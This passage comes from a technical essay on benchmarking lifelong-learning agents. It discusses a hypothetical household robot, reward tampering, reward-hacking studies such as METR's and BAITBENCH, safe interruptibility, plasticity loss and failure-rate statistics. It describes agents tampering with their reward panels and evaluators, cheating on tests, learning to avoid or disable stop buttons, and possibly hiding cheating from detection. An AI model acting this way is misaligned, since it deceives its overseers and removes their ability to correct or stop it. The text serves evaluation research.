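How much this harms later learning depends on the alteration. Suppose it adds 2 to every mark, but the panel can't send more than 5. Entered marks of 3, 4 and 5 then all arrive as 5, so the robot gains nothing by doing better than a 3. Without the cap, the differences between good and bad evenings would remain, and the robot could keep learning to tidy properly. The average gap can't reliably distinguish these cases. The tester should make a forked copy, enter each of the five marks in turn and record what arrives.

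### Measuring corruption at the rating panel

For each evening $t$, let $r_t$ be the true mark, meaning the one the resident would give if she had seen the whole house and the robot had not influenced her. In a simulation, the tester can calculate it. Let $e_t$ be the mark she enters and $\hat r_t$ the mark the robot receives. The gap between received and true reward then has two parts:

$$\hat r_t - r_t = (\hat r_t - e_t) + (e_t - r_t).$$

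The difference $\hat r_t - e_t$ arises between the panel and the robot, and $e_t - r_t$ arises between the state of the house and the resident's mark. A benchmark should report the two differences separately because they can cancel each other out.

Here is an invented lifetime of 300 days. For the first 119 days, all three marks average 3.8. On day 120 the robot alters the panel so that every mark arrives as 5. Its work no longer affects its reward, and over the next 60 days the true mark falls steadily from 3.8 to 2.0, averaging 2.9. The average gap in that period is 2.1, which adds up to

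$$60 \times 2.1 = 126$$

marks that the robot received but didn't earn. If the simulator had restarted the house every night and the robot had altered the panel only once, the total would have been $5 - 3.8 = 1.2$.

The time to first corruption is 120 days. The tester has to decide beforehand how large a gap counts as corruption, as Uesato and colleagues did with their threshold of 10. If a robot finishes its lifetime without altering the panel, the result is "none in 300 days", and how much can be inferred from that about longer deployments depends on the length of the test and the number of lifetimes tested.

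To test whether the robot has learned to corrupt the channel, the tester can have the panel repaired and see how soon the robot alters it again. Suppose a technician fixes the panel on day 180 without changing the robot's weights, and the robot alters it again on day 184. That took 4 days, compared with 120 the first time. The tester can also put a copy of the robot saved on day 60 into the same repaired house. If that copy leaves the panel alone for months, the original robot probably relapsed quickly because of what it had learned, not because the panel is easy to damage. The tester should also record how long the true mark takes to return to 3.8, since the robot has had 60 days of practice at careless work.

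The tester should compare the average received mark with the average true mark over all evenings, including those without a rating, because an agent can raise its average by blocking low marks. Suppose the robot's true marks average 3.4 over 30 evenings, but on the ten worst, which average 2.0, it parks in front of the panel so that the resident can't enter anything. Every mark it receives matches the true one, so the gap is zero on each rated evening, yet the received marks average 4.1. Composer benefited in the same way when its training pipeline discarded examples with broken tool calls.

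### Separating tampering from faults and influence

A worn contact could also make every mark arrive as 5. Kumar and colleagues concede they have no principled way to tell an agent that actively tampers with its feedback from one that merely fails to keep it working. They recommend comparing the tested agent's behaviour with a baseline agent's.

The household test can do this by copying the robot early in its life. For 50 copies, a fault in the panel changes the marks the robot receives and can raise its reward. For another 50, the panel looks and breaks the same way, but the marks reach the robot by a separate line, so a fault can't affect them. Suppose that after 150 days the panel is faulty in 31 of the first group's houses and 3 of the second's. Wear and clumsiness should affect both groups equally, so reward is the likely cause of the difference. The robot could learn to break the panel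 without planning to, if it once bumped into the panel, received a 5 and repeated what it had done.

The robot's influence on the resident appears in $e_t - r_t$, but so do errors the robot didn't cause. She can't see the storeroom, so her mark may have been too high from the first day. She may also have changed her mind for her own reasons, in which case the true mark should change too. To isolate the robot's influence, the tester can copy the simulated resident every month and have the copy mark the same ten rooms. If the average mark rises from 3.0 to 3.8 while she lives with the learning robot, but stays at 3.0 in a matching house with a frozen one, the robot has probably changed how she marks.

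Whether that is a failure depends on how the robot did it. Krueger and colleagues don't want to stop good arguments or evidence from changing people's preferences. The designer of a benchmark therefore has to specify in advance which kinds of influence count as failures. The true mark is also much harder to obtain with real people. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a trading firm whose AI overstates the value of assets that are difficult to price. The firm could find out what the assets are worth by regularly selling everything, but that would be expensive.

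### Reward hacking in current models

Reward hacking is broader than reward-channel corruption. It covers any way of raising a score without doing the intended task, including exploiting a badly written scoring rule without changing it. Researchers had evidence of it in leading models by 2025. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites a June 2025 post by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, titled *Recent frontier models are reward hacking*. It also cites *School of reward hacks*, whose subtitle reports that learning to hack harmless tasks generalises to misaligned behaviour. If that holds for lifelong agents, a corrupted reward could also lead to other failures.

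Some newer tests follow REALab's design but use files instead of blocks. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) puts a scorer in the agent's workspace, where the agent can read it and in some tasks edit it. A separate evaluator, which the agent can't reach, recalculates the result on data the agent hasn't seen. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) similarly compares the agent's reported result with a trusted one. Agents often tried to tamper with the evaluator, but stopped once the researchers locked it. Locking the evaluator is sensible in deployment, but a benchmark that always locks it can't show what the agent would do if a lock failed.

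Agents often take shortcuts when they find them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in three machine-learning tasks, and two language-model judges attributed the improvement to reward hacking in 57.1% of runs. The rate was 76.1% for the Claude Opus agent and 20.8% for Kimi. Kimi's rate was low largely because of inactivity, and it rose to 46.8% when only runs in which Kimi engaged with the task were counted. Adding an explicit rule about validation to the prompt lowered the rate for GPT-5.4, which was also one of the judges, from 62.2% to 37.8%, but the overall rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Because the shortcuts were planted, these figures don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

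Cheating can make a capability measurement almost meaningless. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

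| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | — |

The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model and the same tasks. METR considers none of them robust. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

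A score based only on the finished work can also hide cheating. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who found that agents reached the right result by breaking the rules of the procedure in 27% to 78% of reported successes. Checking records of the whole run can help. *BenchShield* (2026) does this with evidence from the test infrastructure and reports 96% accuracy at detecting reward hacking. It also includes 456 human-labelled runs drawn from more than 31,000 public ones. That accuracy is encouraging, but REALab's detector also did very well until an agent trained against it.

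The risk grows when an agent's reward comes from its own judgement. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) points out that models that grade themselves could gain control of their reward signal. It adds that a language model might learn subtle response patterns that raise its grades without improving its work, which is harder to see than a gridworld agent stepping onto the wrong square.

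METR and *BAITBENCH* tested models that did not learn from the scores, so their results show a readiness to cheat but not how it develops over a lifetime. To study that, a tester could let an agent learn for months from a scorer in its workspace, repair that scorer halfway through, and keep a second evaluator out of the agent's reach. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, and says it could worry more if later models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The second evaluator would help testers check for this. If a lifelong agent has really stopped corrupting its reward, the gap between the two scores should close. If detections fall but the gap remains, the agent may have become better at hiding its cheating.

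## Testing whether people can still correct and stop the agent

If the household robot starts tampering with its rating panel, the resident can still limit the damage as long as she can stop it and teach it to behave differently. For this kind of oversight, she must be able to interrupt the robot, make corrections that last, see what it is doing, and rely on it to ask when it is unsure. The robot's learning can weaken any one of these four abilities and leave the others intact. For example, it might stop the instant she presses the button but forget all her corrections within a week. A benchmark should therefore score each ability separately.

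### Why a learning agent may avoid being stopped

Unlike a program with fixed weights, a learning agent can behave differently after being stopped. It loses the reward it would have earned and doesn't observe how the interrupted job would have turned out, and both affect what it learns.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. If we ignore the walk outside, carrying boxes now earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The shutdowns therefore unintentionally teach the robot to stay indoors and sort, although its owners wanted the boxes brought in. Because shutdowns reduce its reward, the robot might also learn to disable its off switch if it could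 reach it.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong propose treating a stop as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its world. Let $\pi$ be the policy the agent has learned and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ the one it follows when interrupted, such as standing still. $I(h)$ is between 0 and 1 and indicates whether the history $h$ calls for an interruption, for example because someone has pressed the button. $\theta_t$ is the probability that the agent then obeys. The probability that it takes action $a$ is

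$$\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a \mid h).$$

The definition concerns what the agent learns while people interrupt it in this way. At time $t$, let $V^*_t$ be the discounted reward that the best policy would earn from then on if nobody interrupted it again, and let $V^{\pi}_t$ be what the agent's own policy would earn. The agent is safely interruptible if, for every choice of $I$ and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, there is a sequence of $\theta_t$ rising to 1 for which

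$$V^*_t - V^{\pi}_t \to 0.$$

A weaker version requires only the average difference to shrink to zero. Roughly speaking, the agent learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so the warehouse robot keeps going out for boxes. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes the aim as agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions".

Whether an algorithm meets the definition can depend on a single term. Q-learning and a similar method called Sarsa both keep a table of values $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. After receiving a reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, they move the old value towards one of these targets:

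$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}}).$$

If someone stops the robot in $s'$, Sarsa uses the forced action, standing still, as $a_{\text{next}}$, so it lowers its value estimates for places where the robot gets stopped. Q-learning uses the best action available in $s'$, even if the robot was forced to take a different one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also show that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it draws the next action in its target from the agent's own policy.

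The proofs for these methods assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. A house with breakable mugs violates the second assumption, because a broken mug stays broken. The third requires the button to fail sometimes, since an agent that always obeyed might never explore the states past the point where people stop it. The proofs allow the probability of obeying the button at step $t$ to be, for example, $\theta_t = 1 - c/\log t$. With $c = 1$, after a million steps the robot would still ignore the button on about 7% of the steps on which someone holds it down. A smaller $c$ would lower that figure, but a real stop button has to work from the first day, so a tester should measure compliance directly instead of relying on the theorem.

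Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that adjust the policy directly can easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* reports that policy gradient methods, which are of this kind, are not safely interruptible unmodified, though a simple modification sometimes helps. Engineers widely use one policy gradient method, PPO, to train robots and language models.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, trained four algorithms on a small puzzle with an off switch. Q-learning and a variant of Sarsa did not disable the switch. Ordinary Sarsa did, and so did an evolution strategy, which searches for whatever policy earns the most reward overall. A second puzzle contained a bottle of whisky that made the agent's later moves partly random. The two algorithms that had left the switch alone drank the whisky, and the other two avoided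 it. An algorithm that ignores forced changes to its actions does so whether the changes come from a supervisor or from damage it did to itself. A benchmark should therefore include both kinds of test, or it will give high scores to agents that ignore self-inflicted damage.

Copying the best-rated robots' software across a fleet also resembles an evolution strategy, so it could favour robots that avoid being stopped, even if each robot learns by Q-learning.

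### Stops that are meant to teach

People often stop a robot when it is doing something wrong, so treating interruptions as external to the task discards useful feedback. Many robotics researchers therefore do the opposite of what Orseau and Armstrong recommend. *Res-HIL* (2026), for example, penalises the steps just before a person takes over, with the largest penalty on the last one.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show when an agent can learn a task by learning to avoid interventions. If the supervisor steps in whenever the agent departs from the best action, the agent can avoid interventions only by doing the task properly. If she steps in only to prevent one particular mistake, many useless policies also avoid interventions. In their example, a supervisor stops a simulated lander whenever it descends too fast near the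 ground. An agent trained only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. The paper's remedy is to keep the agent close to an earlier policy that already reflects some knowledge of the task.

A fall in the number of stops is therefore ambiguous. The household robot may no longer rush past the coffee table, or it may have learned to stay out of the room where the resident sits. To tell these apart, the tester needs stops that are unrelated to the robot's conduct, so that the robot can't learn anything about tidying from them.

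People are poor at producing such stops. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot as it learned, and they tended to step in when it stalled. Their corrections were better than the robot's own actions in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that the timing of interventions significantly affected how well robots learned, and that operators couldn't strictly follow a protocol for when to intervene. A benchmark should therefore have a program choose the stop times at random.

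### Corrections that don't take or don't last

A correction works only if the agent can still learn from it. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found that standard neural networks gradually lose this ability. They trained networks on a long series of tasks, each with two kinds of picture to tell apart, such as cats and houses. On early tasks, the networks got up to 88% of test pictures right. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse, although the tasks had not become harder. This loss of plasticity is different from forgetting, which affects what a network has already learned.

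They found the same problem in a simulated four-legged robot trained with PPO. Even when the floor's friction stayed constant, the robot's performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it failed in every episode. If a household robot lost its ability to learn in the same way, the resident could press the button and explain the rule as often as she liked without changing what it did the next day.

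Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for this effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. They repeatedly trained each model on eight languages in turn. After each round of eight, they taught a copy Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy. Every model eventually became slower to learn, the smallest after the first round and one with 83 million parameters after the seventh. From a curve fitted to their results, they estimate that a model with a billion parameters would start to slow after about 1.8 trillion tokens of training. The effect was fairly small, and learning a language from 5 billion tokens is very different from learning one household rule, so these results don't show that large models become impossible to correct.

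*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that networks can stay plastic when the world changes gradually instead of abruptly. The robot might therefore lose less plasticity in a calm household than the laboratory tests suggest. However, the walking robot lost its plasticity on a floor that never changed, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that small models lost plasticity when trained on a constant mixture of languages. One likely reason in the robot's case is that an agent's changing behaviour keeps changing the data it learns from.

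An agent can also learn too readily. If one evening's marks can substantially change its behaviour, the marks it gets in April may undo a correction made in March. Dohare and colleagues remark that when engineers continue training a network on new data, the effect is usually "either too large or too small".

The remedies could also interfere with corrections. Dohare and colleagues' method, continual backpropagation, keeps a network plastic by continually replacing a small fraction of its less-used units with random new ones. It worked well in their experiments, but a correction that applies only when guests stay overnight may depend on seldom-active units, which are the ones the method replaces. Nobody appears to have tested this. A benchmark could test it by re-checking rarely used corrections.

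### Seeing what the agent is doing

A supervisor can also lose track of an agent that still obeys every command. Langlois and Everitt built a small environment in which the agent chose between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, which gave a higher reward. In both versions, the agent got more reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward than by doing the task as intended. If the agent chose the real task, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation and aborted the real run if the policy exploited the flaw there.

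In all 100 training runs, Q-learning tried to cheat in both the simulation and reality, and kept getting caught. The evolution strategy completed the task without cheating in the simulation but cheated in reality, which earned it the most reward. Langlois and Everitt still consider Q-learning arguably preferable, because its failure made the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

The tester can show an observer the household robot's live status and activity log, then ask what the robot did in the past hour and what it will do next. The tester can check the answers against the simulator's record. If the observer is right 90% of the time in the first month and 60% in the tenth, either the robot has become harder to follow or the house has become busier. To help tell which, the tester can repeat the test in the current house with a copy of the robot frozen on its first day.

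### How often an agent should ask

An agent that asks before every action is safe but useless. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that, in general, an agent learning in a setting where some mistakes are irreparable either asks its mentor constantly or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes can be repaired, the agent can ask less and less often while its performance approaches the best achievable.

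*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to agents that also have to earn reward, in a world without resets. The agent asks its mentor for help in unfamiliar situations and assumes that what it learned in one state carries over to similar ones. Over a lifetime of $T$ steps, the number of questions and the total reward lost relative to the mentor both grow more slowly than $T$, so the average number of questions and the average loss per step fall towards zero.

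That guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the total loss grows roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

Halving the bound on the average loss per step requires a lifetime 16 times as long when $n = 1$, and $2^{22}$ (about 4 million) times as long when $n = 10$. An agent may do much better than its worst case, but a tester can't assume it will. The mentor in this theory also follows a fixed policy, whereas a resident's wishes change. A good household robot should therefore ask less as it gets to know her, then ask more again after her wishes change.

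### DomusMind

DomusMind, the smart-home benchmark by Xu and colleagues, tests whether people can still correct and stop the agent in a world that never resets. At each step, which represents an hour, the simulator may suggest one action, such as switching on a light when someone moves, cooling a hot room or unlocking the door for a delivery. The agent can act on the suggestion, ask first or hold back.

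Two numbers describe the simulated user, her tolerance of automation $\alpha$ and her sensitivity about privacy $\beta$. She approves a suggestion of type $k$ with probability

$$p = b_0 + b_k + w_1\alpha - w_2\beta,$$

cut off at 0 and 1. The last term applies only to sensitive suggestions, such as unlocking the door. The simulator draws her answer afresh each time. It counts a safety violation when the agent acts on a sensitive suggestion that she would have refused, and a success when the agent either leaves an unwanted action undone or completes a wanted one.

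Xu and colleagues compared four policies in a mixed-drift test. During the test, the user becomes less tolerant of automation and wants more privacy, while the devices fail more often, respond more slowly and drop offline. These changes begin at about hour 90, and the earlier conditions return at about hour 320.

| Policy | Success rate | Violations per 100 sensitive suggestions | Share of suggestions on which it asked |
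|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.44 | 0.00 | 25% |
| Learns the user's preferences once, then stops | 0.41 | 10.57 | 19% |
| Keeps learning, and asks when unsure | 0.60 | 0.51 | 90% |
| Knows the user's true preferences | 0.49 | 14.48 | 44% |

The informed policy had 28 times as many violations as the learning policy, because the learning policy's uncertainty made it ask the user for approval. The informed policy knew $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but those determine only how likely she is to approve, not her answer in a given case. If she approves 80% of deliveries, an agent that always unlocks the door without asking commits 20 violations per 100 deliveries. When an agent asks, the simulator carries out the action only if she agrees, so the agent can't commit a violation.

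The unreliable devices don't explain this difference. When only the user's preferences changed, the informed policy had the same violation rate, 14.48 per 100, and a slightly higher success rate, 0.53. When only the devices changed, it never asked and had 25.43 violations per 100. Xu and colleagues emphasise that knowing someone's preferences can't make up for faulty devices, which is true of success but not of safety.

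The fixed rule had no violations and asked about only a quarter of the suggestions, probably because it asked about every sensitive one and no others. The learning policy's many extra questions may have raised its success rate, but they weren't needed to keep the user safe. Xu and colleagues could change the number of questions by adjusting a threshold, and more questions generally meant more success and fewer violations.

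The experiment is small, and it is short for a test of lifelong agents. The first change comes on the fourth day, and the earlier conditions return about ten days later. The violation rates varied between runs, especially for the policy that learned once, where the standard deviation of 14.54 was larger than the mean. Xu and colleagues don't give the number of runs. The user answers immediately, never tires of being asked, and always knows what she wants. She also can't stop an action that has begun or teach the agent a lasting rule.

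### A test for the household robot

A fuller test would run the robot through a single 300-day lifetime, with forked copies for the comparisons. To test interruption, a program would command the robot to stop for ten minutes about twice a day, at random times. Compliance is the share of commands after which the robot stands still within, say, two seconds. Some commands should come just before the robot finishes a job, when it has the most to lose by obeying.

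To measure avoidance, the tester forks 40 copies of the robot in a house where the living room and the study get equally untidy. The tester randomly picks 20 copies to be stopped only in the living room, and the other 20 are stopped only in the study. Suppose that two months later the first group spends 35% of its working time in the living room and the second group 55%. The stops probably caused the 20-point gap, because nothing else differed systematically between the groups. The tester should exclude the minutes when a robot is standing still under orders, since they would distort the comparison. A gap in the other direction would mean that the robot seeks out interruptions, which is also a fault. A robot may also stay in the room but keep its back to the wall so that nobody can reach its stop button. The simulator should therefore record how often a person could reach the button, and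 the tester should compare the result with that of copies that nobody stops.

A few of the stops should be scheduled. Orseau and Armstrong point out that an agent that knows when it will be interrupted, such as at 2 a.m. every night, should prepare for it, and that this may need a completely different solution. For example, the household robot should put down any vase it is holding before 2 a.m.

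To test correction, the resident teaches the robot twenty small rules over its lifetime, such as leaving the newspaper on the armchair. The first measure is how many lessons each rule takes. If similar rules take three lessons in the first month and nine in the tenth, while a new robot in the same house still needs three, the old robot has probably lost plasticity.

The second measure is how long each rule lasts. The tester re-checks it after a day, a week, a month and six months, in forks with learning switched off. Some robots might leave the newspaper alone without being told, so the tester also keeps copies that never received the correction. Let $c_d$ be the share of trials in which the corrected copies follow the rule after $d$ days, and $u_d$ the same share for the uncorrected ones. The part of the correction that remains is

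$$R_d = \frac{c_d - u_d}{c_0 - u_0}.$$

If the shares are 0.95 and 0.15 at first, and 0.60 and 0.20 after six months, then $R_{180} = 0.40/0.80 = 0.5$, so half the effect is gone. A rule that lasts forever isn't ideal either, because the resident may change her mind. The tester should withdraw a few rules and count how many lessons the agent needs to drop them. A single stray remark from a visitor shouldn't be enough to overturn a rule.

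All this takes up the resident's time, so the benchmark should allow every robot the same amount of human attention. *UniIntervene* (2026) measures attention as the number of steps on which a person intervenes, divided by all the robot's steps. This ratio is easy to calculate, but it leaves out time spent watching. A person who steps in only once may still have had to watch the robot all afternoon. A household benchmark should count minutes of watching, answering and teaching, and report requests per hour separately, because twenty short interruptions may bother the resident more than one long one.

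Suppose the budget is 60 minutes a week and each question takes 30 seconds to answer. If one suggestion came up in each of the resident's 112 waking hours, a robot that checked with her on 90% of them would ask about 101 questions, which would take her about 50 minutes to answer and leave about 10 for everything else, including corrections. After the budget runs out, she no longer answers, and the robot has to choose between leaving a job undone and acting without permission. The stop button must keep working regardless of the budget, but the benchmark should still record the time she spends on it.

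The tester should repeat the test with different amounts of human attention, because the ranking of the agents may change. One robot might cause no accidents with 60 minutes of attention a week but eight a year with 10 minutes, while another causes two a year in both cases. The first robot is the better choice only if the resident will still give it an hour a week in its tenth month.

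## Choosing the length of the test and reading the result

No finite test can show that an agent will never fail. A robot that has avoided mugs for 300 days may tip one over on day 301. But a tester who has seen no failures can calculate how often they might still occur.

### What a clean run still allows

Suppose an agent has the same small probability $p$ of failing at every step, whatever happened before. The chance of $N$ clean steps in a row is then $(1-p)^N$. To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, the tester rules out every value of $p$ that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value left satisfies

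$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

If an agent completes ten million test steps without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate at about 3 in ten million steps. That could still mean about 300 failures in a billion steps.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications can only claim a complication rate below about 3%. The approximation works well for more than 30 cases.

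Rare failures require very long tests. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) studied how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Its target, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports it, was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, which is 275 million miles.

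Someone deciding whether to keep a robot may care more about the next failure than about an upper limit. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated the chance that software with a constant failure rate survives a further time $t$ after running cleanly for $t_0$. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the rate, it is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

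After 300 days without a failure, the robot has an even chance of running another 300 without one. An observer with good reasons to trust the design could start from a more favourable estimate. But in one example, an observer who wants even odds of a million hours without failure after testing for only 1,000 must have been nearly that confident before the test began.

### When the hazard rate changes

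The hazard rate is the probability of a first failure in the next step, given none so far. The rule of three assumes that this rate stays constant, which is doubtful for an agent that keeps changing. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures after the repair can give confidence that it didn't. A lifelong agent modifies itself after every batch of experience, and any of those updates could also introduce a fault.

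Consider two agents, each with a 95% chance of surviving a test of one million steps. The first has a constant hazard rate. Its chance of surviving ten million steps is that of surviving ten such tests in a row,

$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%.$$

The second agent's hazard rate grows in proportion to time. The total hazard it has faced by time $t$ then grows with $t^2$, so a lifetime ten times as long brings a hundred times the hazard. Its chance of surviving is

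$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.6\%.$$

Both agents pass the million-step test equally often, so a pass is no evidence about which kind of agent the tester has.

Researchers have argued over the shape of this curve for language-model agents, though they studied failures at ordinary tasks in models that don't learn. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that the hazard is constant over the course of a task, measured by how long a person would need, so that an agent has a half-life like a radioactive atom. He changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted curves in which the total hazard grows roughly as $t^{0.6}$. If that held for our robot, a 95% chance of surviving a million steps would imply about an 82% chance of surviving ten million.

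By contrast, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports an accelerating hazard, and *Beyond pass@1* (2026) concludes that reliability falls faster than a constant failure rate would predict. The second paper gives the example of a model that should have completed 33.0% of long tasks but completed 22.2%. The average over the paper's ten models doesn't support this conclusion. They completed 76.3% of short tasks, so a constant failure rate would predict about $0.763^4 \approx 34\%$ for tasks four times as long, but they completed 50.5%.

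*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that curves of this kind can't settle the question, because a falling hazard may only reflect differences between cases. In an invented fleet of 100 robots, half have a 30% chance of failing each month and the other half have a 1% chance. In the first month, 15.5% of the fleet fails on average. After a year, nearly all the fragile robots have failed, and about 1.4% of the survivors fail in the next month. The fleet's hazard has fallen by a factor of about ten, although no robot has become safer.

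Running the same task repeatedly can distinguish between these explanations. In Zhao's model, if the hazard is constant within each task, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds at a task twice as long. If both runs succeed more often than that, the hazard rises within tasks. In an earlier release of METR's data, Zhao found signs of a rising hazard for all five frontier models. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The data can't confirm the assumptions behind either result, and tasks whose difficulty has little to do with human time could produce the same pattern.

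A lifelong benchmark makes it easier to measure how an agent's failure rate changes with age, because it tests the same agent at several ages. If a failure doesn't end the agent's lifetime, the tester can compare how often the same robot tips over mugs in its first and tenth months. If a failure does end it, such as a fall down the stairs, the tester needs to run enough robots for long enough to count how many fail at each age.

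Extrapolating from a fitted curve is much weaker evidence. Ord reports that two curves fit the data for AI agents about equally well, but their estimates of the longest task an agent completes 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20.

Despite these problems, the rule of three is useful for rejecting claims. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that a calculation that assumes the best possible conditions helps expose overoptimistic claims. For example, ten million test steps without a failure are not enough to support a developer's claim of fewer than one failure in a billion steps, even if nothing drifts.

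### Counting lifetimes instead of steps

The steps in a single lifetime aren't independent trials, even if there are millions of them. Suppose half of all household robots happen to learn a careless route in their first week and tip a mug every day from then on, while the other half never tip one. A tester who follows one robot for ten million steps has a 50% chance of choosing a careful one. The rule of three would then give a limit of 3 failures in ten million steps, but that limit wouldn't apply to the careless half.

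The tester should therefore count lifetimes. If a share $q$ of lifetimes contains a failure, the chance that $n$ independent lifetimes are all clean is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Clean lifetimes | Upper limit on the share of lifetimes that fail (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Researchers often test a reinforcement-learning algorithm with only a few random seeds, each of which starts a separate run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) attributes this to the growing amount of computing that benchmarks need, and recommends reporting intervals instead of single scores. Coursey and colleagues used five seeds. Even if all five runs of an algorithm in Safe Continual World had been free of spills, almost half of further runs could still contain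 one.

One run in that world took 12 to 14 hours. At that rate, 59 consecutive runs would take about a month per algorithm, or over seven months for all seven. Running several at once would take considerably less time. The testing would be expensive for a university group, but a company about to sell a million robots could afford it.

The number 59 applies only if no lifetime fails. If the tester allows one failure, the same limit requires 93 lifetimes. The tester must choose one of these plans in advance, because stopping at 59 after a clean result but continuing to 93 after a failure gives a bad agent two chances to pass. The number also rises if the benchmark misses failures. If it catches only 64% of planted failures, even a clean result requires 93 lifetimes.

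Comparing two agents takes even more runs. A tester needs about 430 lifetimes of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that fails in 10% of lifetimes and one that fails in 5%. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to plan such comparisons for average performance, and warn that the actual error rates of the usual tests can differ from the stated ones when the tests' assumptions fail. *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) examined confidence intervals calculated by resampling the existing runs, a common method, and found them unreliable with fewer than 100 seeds for each combination of algorithm and environment.

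The lifetimes also have to be independent and typical. Fifty-nine forks made in the sixth month share the same six months of learning, so they provide evidence only about that one robot's future. Fifty-nine robots in the same simulated house likewise provide evidence only about that house. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states the general requirement that each test case must be as likely in the test as in real operation. For the household robot, the tester would have to draw houses, residents and sequences of events at the frequencies expected among customers.

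### Checking without crying wolf

A tester who follows a robot over its lifetime will want to check it repeatedly and raise an alarm if it gets worse, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. The James Lind Library, which documents the history of medical trials, describes a 1974 calculation of this effect by the statistician Klim McPherson. Testing accumulating data ten times, with a 5% chance of a false positive each time, raised the overall chance to nearly 20%. With separate data for each test, it would have been 40%. Using a significance level of 1.07% for each test brought the overall chance back to 5%.

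That correction works when the tester knows the number of looks beforehand, but a deployment has no planned end. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) proves that a tester can't keep the same significance requirement throughout a test of unlimited length. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that someone who checks a stable model daily at the 5% level will almost certainly get false alarms within a year. In simulated 30-day monitoring, *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that using a stricter threshold to correct for the number of tests greatly reduced false alarms but often made real drift harder to detect.

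A confidence sequence solves the problem for estimates. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains the difference from an ordinary interval. If $\mu$ is the true rate and $C_n$ the interval after $n$ observations, then

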